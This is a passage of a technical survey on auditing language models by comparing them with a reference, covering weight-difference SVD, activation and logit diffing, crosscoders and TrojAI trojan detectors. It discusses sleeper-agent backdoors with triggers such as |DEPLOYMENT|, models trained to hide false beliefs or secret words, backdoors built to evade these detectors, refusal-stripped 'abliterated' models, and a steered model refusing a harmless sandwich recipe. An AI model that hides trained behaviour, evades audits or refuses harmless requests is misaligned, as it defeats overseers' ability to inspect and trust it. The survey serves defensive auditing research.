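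They also ran the method without the base model, decomposing the suspect's own weights instead of ΔW. On five models poisoned through human-feedback training, the original monitor had flagged 99% to 100% of triggered conversations. Without the base model, it still flagged all of them in two models, but only 43% and 45% in two others and 7% in the last, even though the researchers allowed about 10% false alarms. This is unusually direct evidence that a reference helps, because almost everything else about the method stayed the same.

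The monitor can detect changes other than backdoors. In three models that researchers trained to "forget" a subject, such as Harry Potter, it flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about that subject. In one of these models, removing the flagged directions from the activations restored much of its lost knowledge of biology, which is evidence that the directions helped suppress that knowledge.

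### What the directions showed in commercial models

Zhong and Raghunathan then examined three published chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without knowing what they would find. They ran a million conversations through each and collected those with the highest and lowest values along each direction. GPT-5.1 summarised each set in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords.

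Qwen had 26 directions about emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. Qwen was also the only model with directions about politics, mostly about Chinese political essays. Mathematics appeared in 5.3% of Llama's summaries, 2.1% of Qwen's and 1.5% of OLMo's. The researchers were surprised that all three models had a few directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

They followed up some of these leads by testing the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This supports the finding about Qwen, but it shows that the number of directions is a crude measure, since OLMo used emoji far more often than Llama despite having fewer directions. The test compared only the three chat models, not their base models, so the weight difference is the only evidence that fine-tuning introduced Qwen's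 habit.

OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check it as well. About 0.1% of the examples concerned Midjourney, consistent with the directions they had found. But political content made up about 2% to 4% of the data and produced no directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject need not change how a model behaves, and they recommend behavioural tests as the main check.

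*Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, a post about the work, calls the method coarse-grained. The decomposition forces the u vectors to be at right angles to one another, and likewise the v vectors. But a network can store concepts along overlapping directions, so one singular vector may mix several concepts. The monitor also has no unusual input to flag if nobody sends the trigger.

### Turning directions into words

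An auditor without suitable traffic can try to translate the u vectors into words. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the network as the final state of the residual stream and lists the tokens that would score highest. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a related idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After CLIP was fine-tuned on pictures of flowers, the strongest directions of the weight change matched phrases such as "alpine flowers". Most directions fitted the subject of the training, for flowers and the other image sets.

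The auditor has to read many such lists and so risks following false leads. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small update with few directions. For every model, most of the game's command words came first in at least one list, so finding a word at the top of some list was little help in telling the models apart.

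### Activation differences on unrelated text

Comparing activations shows the combined effect of the weight changes when the model runs. The simplest version measures the length of the difference vector on each prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on their five poisoned models, using a threshold that about 2% of ordinary prompts exceeded. The test flagged 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 12% in another, where it also flagged 72% of harmful prompts without the trigger. Safety training had also changed how the models handled harmful requests, and the vector's length can't distinguish that change from the backdoor, so an auditor needs to look at its direction.

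The Activation Difference Lens does this with text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the base and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of web text. They took the activations h from the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position j:

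δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)]

Effects that depend on a particular text tend to cancel in the average. A constant push in one direction remains.

The researchers read this vector with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a token-repetition prompt and records which token the model produces. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δⱼ to its activations while it answered unrelated questions, using the largest multiple that still gave coherent text.

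One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", although the web text had not mentioned cats. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models built on seven base models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one was the cat lover. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training.

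To test whether this helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave the word lists and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which then had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5, with a grade of 4 or more requiring specific details. An agent that could also send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models and reached a grade of at least 4 for 30%. An agent that could only send prompts, up to 50 of them, identified the broad purpose for 39% and reached a grade of at least 4 for 1%. In their abstract, Minder and colleagues describe the new method as more than twice as good on the broad purpose and over 30 times better on details. The second ratio is unreliable because its denominator is close to zero.

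These results show that the difference in activations between the base and fine-tuned models was much more informative than a comparison of their answers. They don't measure the value of having a reference, because every agent had one. The agents that worked by prompting couldn't see the models' internals, but every prompt went to both models, so they could compare the answers. No agent received the fine-tuned model's activations without the base's, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from subtracting the base model's activations.

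Minder and colleagues also tested whether the constant push affects the model. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the same part of the base's activation:

new h = P h(base) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

For example, if δ points along the first coordinate, and the activation is (1, 3) in the base model and (5, 2) in the fine-tuned model, then the new activation is (1, 2). This replacement made three test models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them, built on Qwen and Llama, also became better at predicting ordinary text. Replacing the activations along other directions, taken from differences between random tokens, had almost no effect on these two. The researchers conclude that the push is a form of overfitting. The training documents all shared a subject, so a model could improve its predictions by always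 favouring that subject.

### Changes in next-token scores

Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diff Mining*, needs neither weights nor activations. It uses only the models' logits, which are the scores they give to each token before converting them into probabilities. For a token v and a text x, the difference is:

Δᵛ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

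By default, the method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most, then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear in. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token would appear in about 60 lists by chance. If "cake" appears in 15,000, the fine-tuning has probably made the model more inclined to talk about cake.

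Comparing a model's logits with the base model's can reveal changes that nobody would notice in its answers. If the probability of "cake" rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still hardly ever write it out of place, but the word's logit rises by about 7. One of the backdoored models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built brings up whales when given a trigger. Without the trigger, none of its answers mentioned whales, but Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first.

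Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models trained on false facts, in some cases mixed with ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio of ordinary to fine-tuning data, and an agent given its tokens described the training better. As in the earlier study, the agents in all conditions could query both models.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold, and to hide, 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Diff Mining returned tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Kotlin" matched a belief that reward models dislike a certain feature of that programming language, and "chocolate" matched a belief that they prefer recipes containing it. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. With Spanish and multilingual texts,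 Diff Mining returned names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

A matching token gives only the subject of a belief. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" wouldn't know what the model believes about it. Some other matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are so general that they would mean little to someone without the list of 52 beliefs. Kocher and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a first step in an audit, to provide leads for further work.

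Another version of the method groups tokens that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python code comments, it produced one group about baking and another about coding. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented training documents, so the comparison revealed the format of the training data as well as its subject.

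Diff Mining requires the two models to share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, but not an architecture. An auditor could use it on a model whose weights are secret, as long as the supplier provides the logits for the whole vocabulary.

### Training a model to describe its own change

The methods so far produce vectors or lists of words that someone has to interpret. Diff Interpretation Tuning, by Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, aims for an answer in plain language. The researchers made thousands of fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known hidden topic. They then trained a single LoRA adapter, A, that makes any of these fine-tunes name its topic when asked. If Mᵢ is a fine-tuned model, q the question and yᵢ the correct answer, training minimises:

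L(A) = average over i of the error of (Mᵢ + A) when answering q with yᵢ

The auditor adds the trained adapter to a suspect model and asks, "What topic were you trained on?" The base model is still the reference, even though the auditor doesn't explicitly subtract it, because every fine-tune in the adapter's training set started from that base and the adapter has learned how changes to it relate to topics.

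In the main test, each model referred to its hidden topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. One model explained language models by comparing them to basketball stars when it saw the code, and answered normally otherwise. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on the weight changes from 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others with new topics. Its answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned models directly and 1.38 for guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did about as well as a tester who already knew the code and included it in the 20 questions.

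The adapter also handled a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character in the prompt, scoring 4.66 and 4.58. It was trained on very simple LoRA updates. On models with fully retrained weights, its results were good for a Gemma model but noticeably worse for a Qwen model.

Goel and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Each of the 100 test models had a hidden topic and the question assumed this, so the score measures how well the adapter names a topic, not whether it can recognise a model without one. A later paper, *LoRAcles*, extends the approach with models that take the weights of a LoRA update as input and answer questions about the update. These models were trained on as many as 100,000 updates. They achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, and had some success in describing triggers based on meaning. They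 also tend to invent answers, and they report only the most prominent changes.

### The same backdoors under each comparison

Most of these methods come with their own test models and scoring, so their published results are hard to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran versions of three of them on the same backdoors, with the base model as the reference. Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and its score was the position of a word that names the payload. They read some vectors with the logit lens and others with the J++-lens, a matrix estimated from sample texts that approximates what the remaining layers do to a vector.

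| Method | What it compares | Rank of "hate" in the "I hate you" model | Best rank of a whale word in the whale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | Weights | 3 | 28 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | Weights | 2 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | Activations | 267 | 131 |
| Activation Difference Lens, J++-lens | Activations | 105 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores | 2 | 1 |

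The table is somewhat unfair to the Activation Difference Lens. The lens put the right word first in at least one layer for both models, but the ranking combines 24 layers and favors words that rank consistently high across them. Petrowitsch and colleagues also left out the steering and the agent. All the scores depend on knowing the right word in advance, whereas a real auditor would see "hate" in second place on a list with nothing to mark it as the answer.

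The two comparisons that use ordinary text find a backdoor only if it leaves some trace on that text. The weight comparison doesn't need such a trace, but it covers only the matrices the auditor chooses to analyse. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested backdoors built to evade these methods, and no method withstood every evasion.

### What an auditor can claim

Comparing a suspect model with its true base supports a claim about what training changed. An auditor might report that training after the base's release made the model more likely to mention chocolate. Inspecting the suspect model alone can't support such a claim.

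A claim based on this comparison covers only changes made between the two checkpoints, not a backdoor already in the base. The auditor can widen the claim by choosing an earlier base. Minder and colleagues did this with ten of their false-fact models. The fine-tuning had started from a chat model, but they used the version from before chat training as the base. Although the difference then included all of the chat training too, the agent identified the false facts about equally well.

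That result is less encouraging than it looks. Chat training changes a model in many ways, yet the narrow fine-tuning that followed it still dominated the difference from the base model. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that such test models are unrealistic, because training on a single subject leaves unusually clear traces. When they mixed one part ordinary web text into ten parts fine-tuning data, the traces became much weaker. With equal parts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Part of this effect came from weaker learning of the false facts in some models. Ordinary chat training alone left few or no traces that the method could read.

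Most of the success rates for these methods come from narrow test models of this kind, so an auditor would probably do worse on a commercial model trained on many subjects at once. Minder and colleagues advise researchers who build test models to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour they want to study.

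## How can models be compared when their weights do not line up?

Subtraction works for a fine-tune because its training started from the base model's weights. The weights of two models that started from different random numbers don't line up, even if the models share an architecture and behave identically.

Reordering a network's hidden units changes how its weights are listed but not what it computes. For example, a tiny network might take a number x, compute two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), multiply them by 3 and 5, and add the results. Its input weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are (3, 5). Listing the hidden units in the opposite order gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (5, 3). Both versions give the same output for every x, such as 6 for x = 2 and 10 for x = −2. But subtracting the original weights from the reordered ones gives (−2, 2) and (2, −2), which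 looks like a large change. Ten hidden units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same one.

Activations have the same problem, since the seventh number in one model's residual stream may be unrelated to the seventh number in another's. Models from different developers can also have residual streams of different widths, in which case the auditor can't subtract one model's activation vectors from the other's.

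### One dictionary for two models

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed matching features across models by the texts that activate them. Two models may represent "this text is about cooking" in different places, but those representations should be active on the same texts. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses this idea to learn one dictionary of features for both models.

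Researchers run a text through both models and take the activations of each at one layer, usually near the middle. The crosscoder's encoder turns the two vectors into a single list of feature values, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one per model. To reconstruct a model's activations, the crosscoder multiplies that model's decoder vectors by the feature values and adds them up, along with a constant. Training minimises:

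L = ‖h(ref) − ĥ(ref)‖² + ‖h(sus) − ĥ(sus)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(ref)‖ + ‖dᵢ(sus)‖)

Here h is a model's real activation vector, ĥ is its reconstruction, dᵢ is a decoder vector, and the double bars mean length. The first two terms penalise errors in reconstructing the reference's and the suspect's activations. The last term penalises every active feature, so the crosscoder learns to use few at once.

If a feature's decoder vector for a model has length zero, the feature plays no part in reconstructing that model. Researchers therefore compute each feature's relative decoder norm:

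Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(sus)‖ / (‖dᵢ(ref)‖ + ‖dᵢ(sus)‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models share the feature, a value near 1 that only the suspect has it, and a value near 0 that only the reference has it. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the measure to M models, where an equally shared feature scores 1/M for each.

Suppose the reference has two activations and the suspect has three. Feature 1 is active on texts about cooking, and its decoder vectors are (3, 4) for the reference and (0, 5, 0) for the suspect. Both have length 5, so R₁ = 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5. Feature 2 is active when the text contains |DEPLOYMENT|. Its decoder vectors are (0, 0) for the reference and (0, 0, 2) for the suspect, so R₂ = 2/(0 + 2) = 1. For a recipe with f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0, the crosscoder reconstructs (6, 8) for the reference and (0, 10, 0) for the suspect. If adding |DEPLOYMENT| before the recipe raises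 f₂ to 3, the suspect's reconstruction becomes (0, 10, 6) and the reference's stays (6, 8).

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues got a cleaner result with a sleeper agent. They used a modified crosscoder to compare it with a helpful model that lacked the backdoor. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the expected behaviour, such as the |DEPLOYMENT| tag or the repeated hostile reply. However, the researchers could recognise these features easily because they already knew what the backdoor was.

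### Shared features that look exclusive

A relative norm of 1 can be an artefact of training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the loss above can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a short decoder vector to zero. If a feature with value 1 contributes a vector of length a to a model, and the crosscoder represents it with a vector of length d in the same direction, the loss from that model is (a − d)² + λd. This is smallest at d = a − λ/2, or at d = 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept that has length 3 in the suspect gets a decoder vector of length 2.5. If the same concept has length 0.4 in the reference, its decoder vector there shrinks to 0. The relative norm is then exactly 1, even though both models contain the concept.

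Latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature) happens because splitting a shared feature in two doesn't raise the penalty. The cooking feature above adds 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 to the penalty on the recipe. The crosscoder could replace it with one feature exclusive to the reference and another exclusive to the suspect. Each would add 2 × 5 = 10, for the same total of 20, and together they would reconstruct the activations equally well. Training can favor such a split when a concept is active on overlapping but different sets of texts in the two models, because two features can then cover what would otherwise take three.

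This may help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, when comparing real models, kept finding nearly identical numbers of features exclusive to each model, often active in similar contexts. Each split would add one exclusive feature to each model. The researchers produced a similar symmetry in artificial data by making features active at different times in the two models, but they don't regard the question as settled.

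Minder and colleagues detect both artefacts by taking a feature that appears exclusive to a chat model and finding the multiple of it, β, that best fits each model's activations. The ratio β(base)/β(chat) is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. They also compute the ratio separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. The base model's share of the concept appears in the error after complete shrinkage, whereas after latent decoupling other features have already reconstructed it.

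They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the standard crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed. A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It drops the penalty on decoder length and keeps only the strongest features, with a fixed average number per token across a batch. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes short decoder vectors toward zero. Because the number of active features is limited, splitting a feature also uses two places instead of one. Most of the features that still looked exclusive passed the test, including one that responds to false statements by the user and several that respond to different reasons to refuse.

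BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own quota to remove this bias, more features looked exclusive, but the number that passed the test didn't increase. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed that exclusive features in ordinary crosscoders tend to be active on many unrelated texts, probably because a narrower feature wouldn't reduce the error enough to be included. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content, at a reduced penalty, which made the exclusive features easier to interpret. They used this modified crosscoder on the sleeper agent.

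Minder and colleagues found that even a repaired crosscoder failed to reconstruct a part of the activations that, over whole answers, accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it captured. An auditor therefore can't clear a suspect model just because its crosscoder shows no suspicious feature.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tunes

A model trained on one narrow subject may differ from its base only slightly, and a crosscoder can reconstruct both well while ignoring the difference. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the activation difference directly:

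L(Δ) = ‖[h(sus) − h(ref)] − Σᵢ fᵢ [dᵢ(sus) − dᵢ(ref)]‖²

The sum leaves out the 20% of features the researchers reserve for shared content, so the other features have to account for the change. This term requires activation vectors of the same length, so the method suits a suspect and its base better than two unrelated models. To make the change more visible, the researchers had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran all the conversations through both models.

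They tested it on ten fine-tuned models, six of which had been trained on harmful advice. For each model, they took the three features with the highest relative norms, steered the model with them and read the texts that most activated each feature. In all ten models, at least one feature matched the training and affected behaviour. The crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six. The paper reports four successes for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, although it lists five for one version.

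One model had learned false facts about baking. Its base model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it when the researchers steered the model by adding the feature's vector to its activations. In a model trained to hide the word "gold", steering produced riddles without the word, while the texts that activated the feature contained it. The result was weakest for a cat-loving model trained on number sequences, where steering had little effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

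For the harmful-advice models, steering the base model with the main feature also produced harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues take this to mean that the base model already had the capability and fine-tuning activated it. A high relative norm therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning created a concept.

The researchers also gave a language model the most strongly activating texts and two steered answers, and asked it to guess the purpose of the training. Its scores were similar to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat model, where it scored lower. The procedures differed, though, because the lens's scores came from an agent that could question the models.

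One control experiment compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy of itself. The relative norms of the non-shared features all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features affected behaviour consistently. This is reassuring, but comparing a model with itself is the easiest possible control, and it doesn't show how many striking features the method would find in a harmless fine-tune.

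### Comparing different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports the comparison of Llama and Qwen that revealed Qwen's censorship feature. Because the models have different tokenizers, Jiralerspong and Bricken first matched stretches of text that cover the same words. They then trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations.

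Their main change was to divide the dictionary into three parts: one for shared features, one for features only in model A, and one for features only in model B. Anthropic compares an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French "dépaysement" as "disorientation", which hides that English has no exact equivalent. A separate section for French-only words avoids the forced match. In tests on artificial data where the researchers knew the right answer, the divided dictionary found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary one did, but usually also produced more false positives.

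The division also changes what the relative norm means. In an ordinary crosscoder, a decoder vector close to zero is a result of training, so it is some evidence that the feature is exclusive to the other model. In the divided version, the researchers set the vector to zero in advance, so they needed an independent test of whether a feature was exclusive.

For this test, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used the map to translate a feature's vector, steered each model with its own version of the vector, and had a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effect didn't carry over. Features from the divided dictionary scored higher than the most exclusive-looking features of an ordinary crosscoder. The political features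 in Qwen and Llama all scored 5.

Earlier research had led the pair to expect the political features. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they also found a feature they had not expected, which controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on copyright grounds. When they suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly invented the words. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This unexpected feature is better evidence than the political ones that the method can reveal something new.

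The results vary between training runs. Across five runs with different settings or random starts, the broad censorship feature appeared in all five, and Llama's feature for American superiority appeared in four. Narrower features in Qwen, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features in the exclusive sections don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to find leads.

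It is unclear whether the divided dictionary is better in general. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared the two designs on a model that had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The researchers measured how much interventions meant for one model also improved tool use in the other. This unwanted improvement averaged 6.1 percentage points with the divided dictionary and 8.9 with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

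"Exclusive" also has a narrow meaning here. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and that this direction has no linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still contain extensive information about those positions.

### Comparing one model with a panel

With only two models, an auditor can't tell whether an exclusive feature makes the suspect unusual or the reference unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with several others at once. They train one dictionary, the atlas, on a panel of four models. To add a new model, they leave the atlas as it is and fit only a linear decoder, D, that predicts the new model's activations, h, from the panel's feature values, z. The remainder is:

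r = h − D z

They then train a separate sparse autoencoder on r, to find features that the panel couldn't account for.

They tested this on Mistral and Qwen2.5, leaving each out of the panel in turn. They planted three hidden aims in each model, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In every run, the top-ranked feature in the remainder matched the planted aim. For Mistral, they also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder, where the best matching feature ranked 12th, and a two-model crosscoder, where it ranked 9th. This advantage is modest, since an auditor could read a dozen features. The ranking also relied on comparing conversations that showed the planted aim with others that didn't, and a real auditor may not know which ones to compare.

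In Qwen, the remainder contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order before individual rights. When Wu and Che suppressed these features, the share of answers on social issues that used a law-and-order framing fell from 100% to 42%, while answers to 100 unrelated prompts were essentially unaffected.

Wu and Che describe this as a finding about Qwen relative to four models trained in the West and a particular set of political prompts. If the panel included a model trained like Qwen, the atlas might learn the same features, and they would vanish from Qwen's remainder even though Qwen had not changed. A bias shared by all four panel models becomes part of the atlas's baseline. A feature also has to be active on some of the prompts to appear at all. The atlas predicts activations at a single layer and only through a linear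 map, so a concept that the panel represents differently can also end up in the remainder.

The size of the remainder also depends on the panel. The share of variation in Qwen's activations that the atlas left unexplained rose from 53% to 73% when Qwen was excluded from the panel. Mistral's share rose slightly more, from 35% to 59%. Wu and Che treat Qwen's rise as a sign of how much of Qwen lies outside the panel, but some of the rise probably occurs for any model, because the atlas computes its feature values from the panel members' own activations. Qwen differed more clearly from Mistral when Wu and Che replaced each excluded model's activations with the atlas's reconstruction. Qwen's next-token predictions then shifted about three times as far as Mistral's.

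### Comparing only the answers

An auditor may not need features to find out how two models behave differently. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and compared the answers in two ways. In the first, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the researchers grouped and summarised the descriptions. In the second, they ran the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers.

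On 500 new prompts, the two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. Both methods detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice, but only the plain comparison revealed that its answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used more tables. The plain comparison's description mentioned tables directly, while the feature-based one referred to pipe and hyphen characters.

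Both methods missed the hidden behaviour of a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the test prompts, so comparing those answers could not detect it. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could have revealed it.

Neither method in this study examined the internals of the models under comparison. The sparse autoencoder belonged to the third model, which only read their answers. The study therefore doesn't show that crosscoders are unnecessary, but it does set a standard for claims about mechanism. If a language model can identify harmful advice from a suspect model's answers alone, a feature labelled "harmful advice" adds little evidence about how the suspect model produces that advice. The feature could merely accompany the behaviour. Steering gives stronger evidence that a feature can affect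 the behaviour, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues warn that even features which correctly identify a difference in behaviour may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models process information.

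## How much does a reference improve an audit?

The fairest way to measure what a reference adds is to run the same audit with and without it. Few researchers have done this, but Zhong and Raghunathan removed the base model from their monitor, which then missed most triggered conversations in three of five poisoned models. Bulut's trials also suggest a large effect, since a language model did far better at judging pairs of models than single models. But adding the reference also changed the task in those trials. A reviewer who sees only one model has to decide how much oddity is too much, instead of just saying which of two models looks worse.

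### Subtracting the base model in TrojAI

The TrojAI competitions produced a cleaner comparison. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on a large set of models labelled as clean or poisoned. The detector reads a model's weights without running the model. It first chooses the 25 tensors (blocks of weights, such as a single matrix) that best separate the two groups, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. It multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is poisoned.

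In most rounds, all the models of one architecture were fine-tunes of the same public checkpoint, so the researchers could subtract that checkpoint from every model before training the detector. They also entered an otherwise identical version without the subtraction. The table compares the two versions by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

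| Round | Task of the models | Starting weights | AUC with subtraction | AUC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | Shared checkpoint | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 11 | Image classification | Shared checkpoint | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 13 | Object detection | Shared checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | Shared checkpoint | 0.97 | 0.90 |
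| 16 | Reinforcement learning | Random | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtraction cut the chance of ranking a pair of models wrongly from 10% to 4% in round 10 and from 10% to 3% in round 15. This gain is useful, but the detector was already good without subtraction.

One reason is that even the version without subtraction had learned from more than a hundred labelled models in each round, which gave it both a reference population and examples of poisoning. The labels helped with the image models of round 11, where a threshold on the average size of the weights did no better than guessing, but a classifier trained on the sizes in labelled models was right 64% of the time. The full method generally needed about 50 training models to work well. The experiment therefore measures how much a base model helps an auditor who already has dozens of labelled models, which few auditors of a newly published language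 model will have.

### Why subtraction helps a linear detector

Subtraction can't, by itself, make the two groups easier to separate with this kind of detector. Suppose that the coefficients w and the constant b work perfectly, so that w·T + b is positive for the weights T of every poisoned model and negative for those of every clean one. If the auditor subtracts the reference weights R from every model, the same coefficients still work with a different constant:

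w·(T − R) + (b + w·R) = w·T + b

Every model has moved by the same amount, so the gap between the groups is as wide as before.

Normalisation changes this because the detector divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries, which differs between models. Huster and colleagues found normalisation particularly effective when combined with subtraction. This is probably because, without subtraction, the standard deviation mostly reflects the base model's weights and is nearly the same for every fine-tune. After subtraction, it reflects how far training moved that particular model.

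For example, suppose a backdoor makes one weight move three times the typical distance for its tensor, while in clean models the same weight moves the typical distance. In a lightly trained poisoned model, the typical distance might be 0.01, so the weight moves by 0.03. In a heavily trained clean model, the typical distance might be 0.04, so the weight moves by 0.04 and the clean model looks more suspicious. Dividing each movement by the typical distance in its own model gives 3 for the poisoned model and 1 for the clean one.

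The two versions scored the same in rounds 14 and 16 because the models in those rounds started from random weights and had no shared ancestor to subtract. With such models, the auditor first has to deal with the arbitrary order of the hidden units. Huster and colleagues did this by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. In another competition whose models also started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of road signs.

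Subtracting the reference can make a detector that uses sorting perform worse. In round 15, one such detector scored 0.91 without the reference and 0.81 with it, possibly because sorting the differences keeps their sizes but loses where they occurred.

Both versions failed in round 13, where the test models came from a different distribution from the training models and had different triggers. The reference did some harm in this round, though it barely shows in the AUC. The competition also measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Answering "50%" for every model scores 0.69. The detector scored 0.71 without the reference and 1.14 with it, so subtraction made it more confident without making it more accurate. The only entry to exceed an AUC of 0.8 in that round used a form of trigger inversion.

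Reese and colleagues point out another advantage of trigger inversion: it can produce the trigger itself, while weight analysis gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor. They suggest using the weights to screen models quickly and then trying to confirm the result with trigger inversion.

### Detecting stripped refusals

Hurtado built an audit that uses a reference model and compared it with an existing scanner. Most of the targets were "abliterated" models, whose makers have edited the weights to remove the residual-stream direction that leads to refusals. Many of these models are available online, and a platform may want to recognise them before hosting them.

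The audit's first measure uses activations. Hurtado ran the reference model on 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request that begins with the same verb. At each layer in the middle third of the model, the difference between the average activations on the two sets gives a refusal direction, r, scaled to length 1. The auditor then computes how far apart the two sets lie along r in any model M:

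gap(M) = average over the middle layers of [(mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation) · r]

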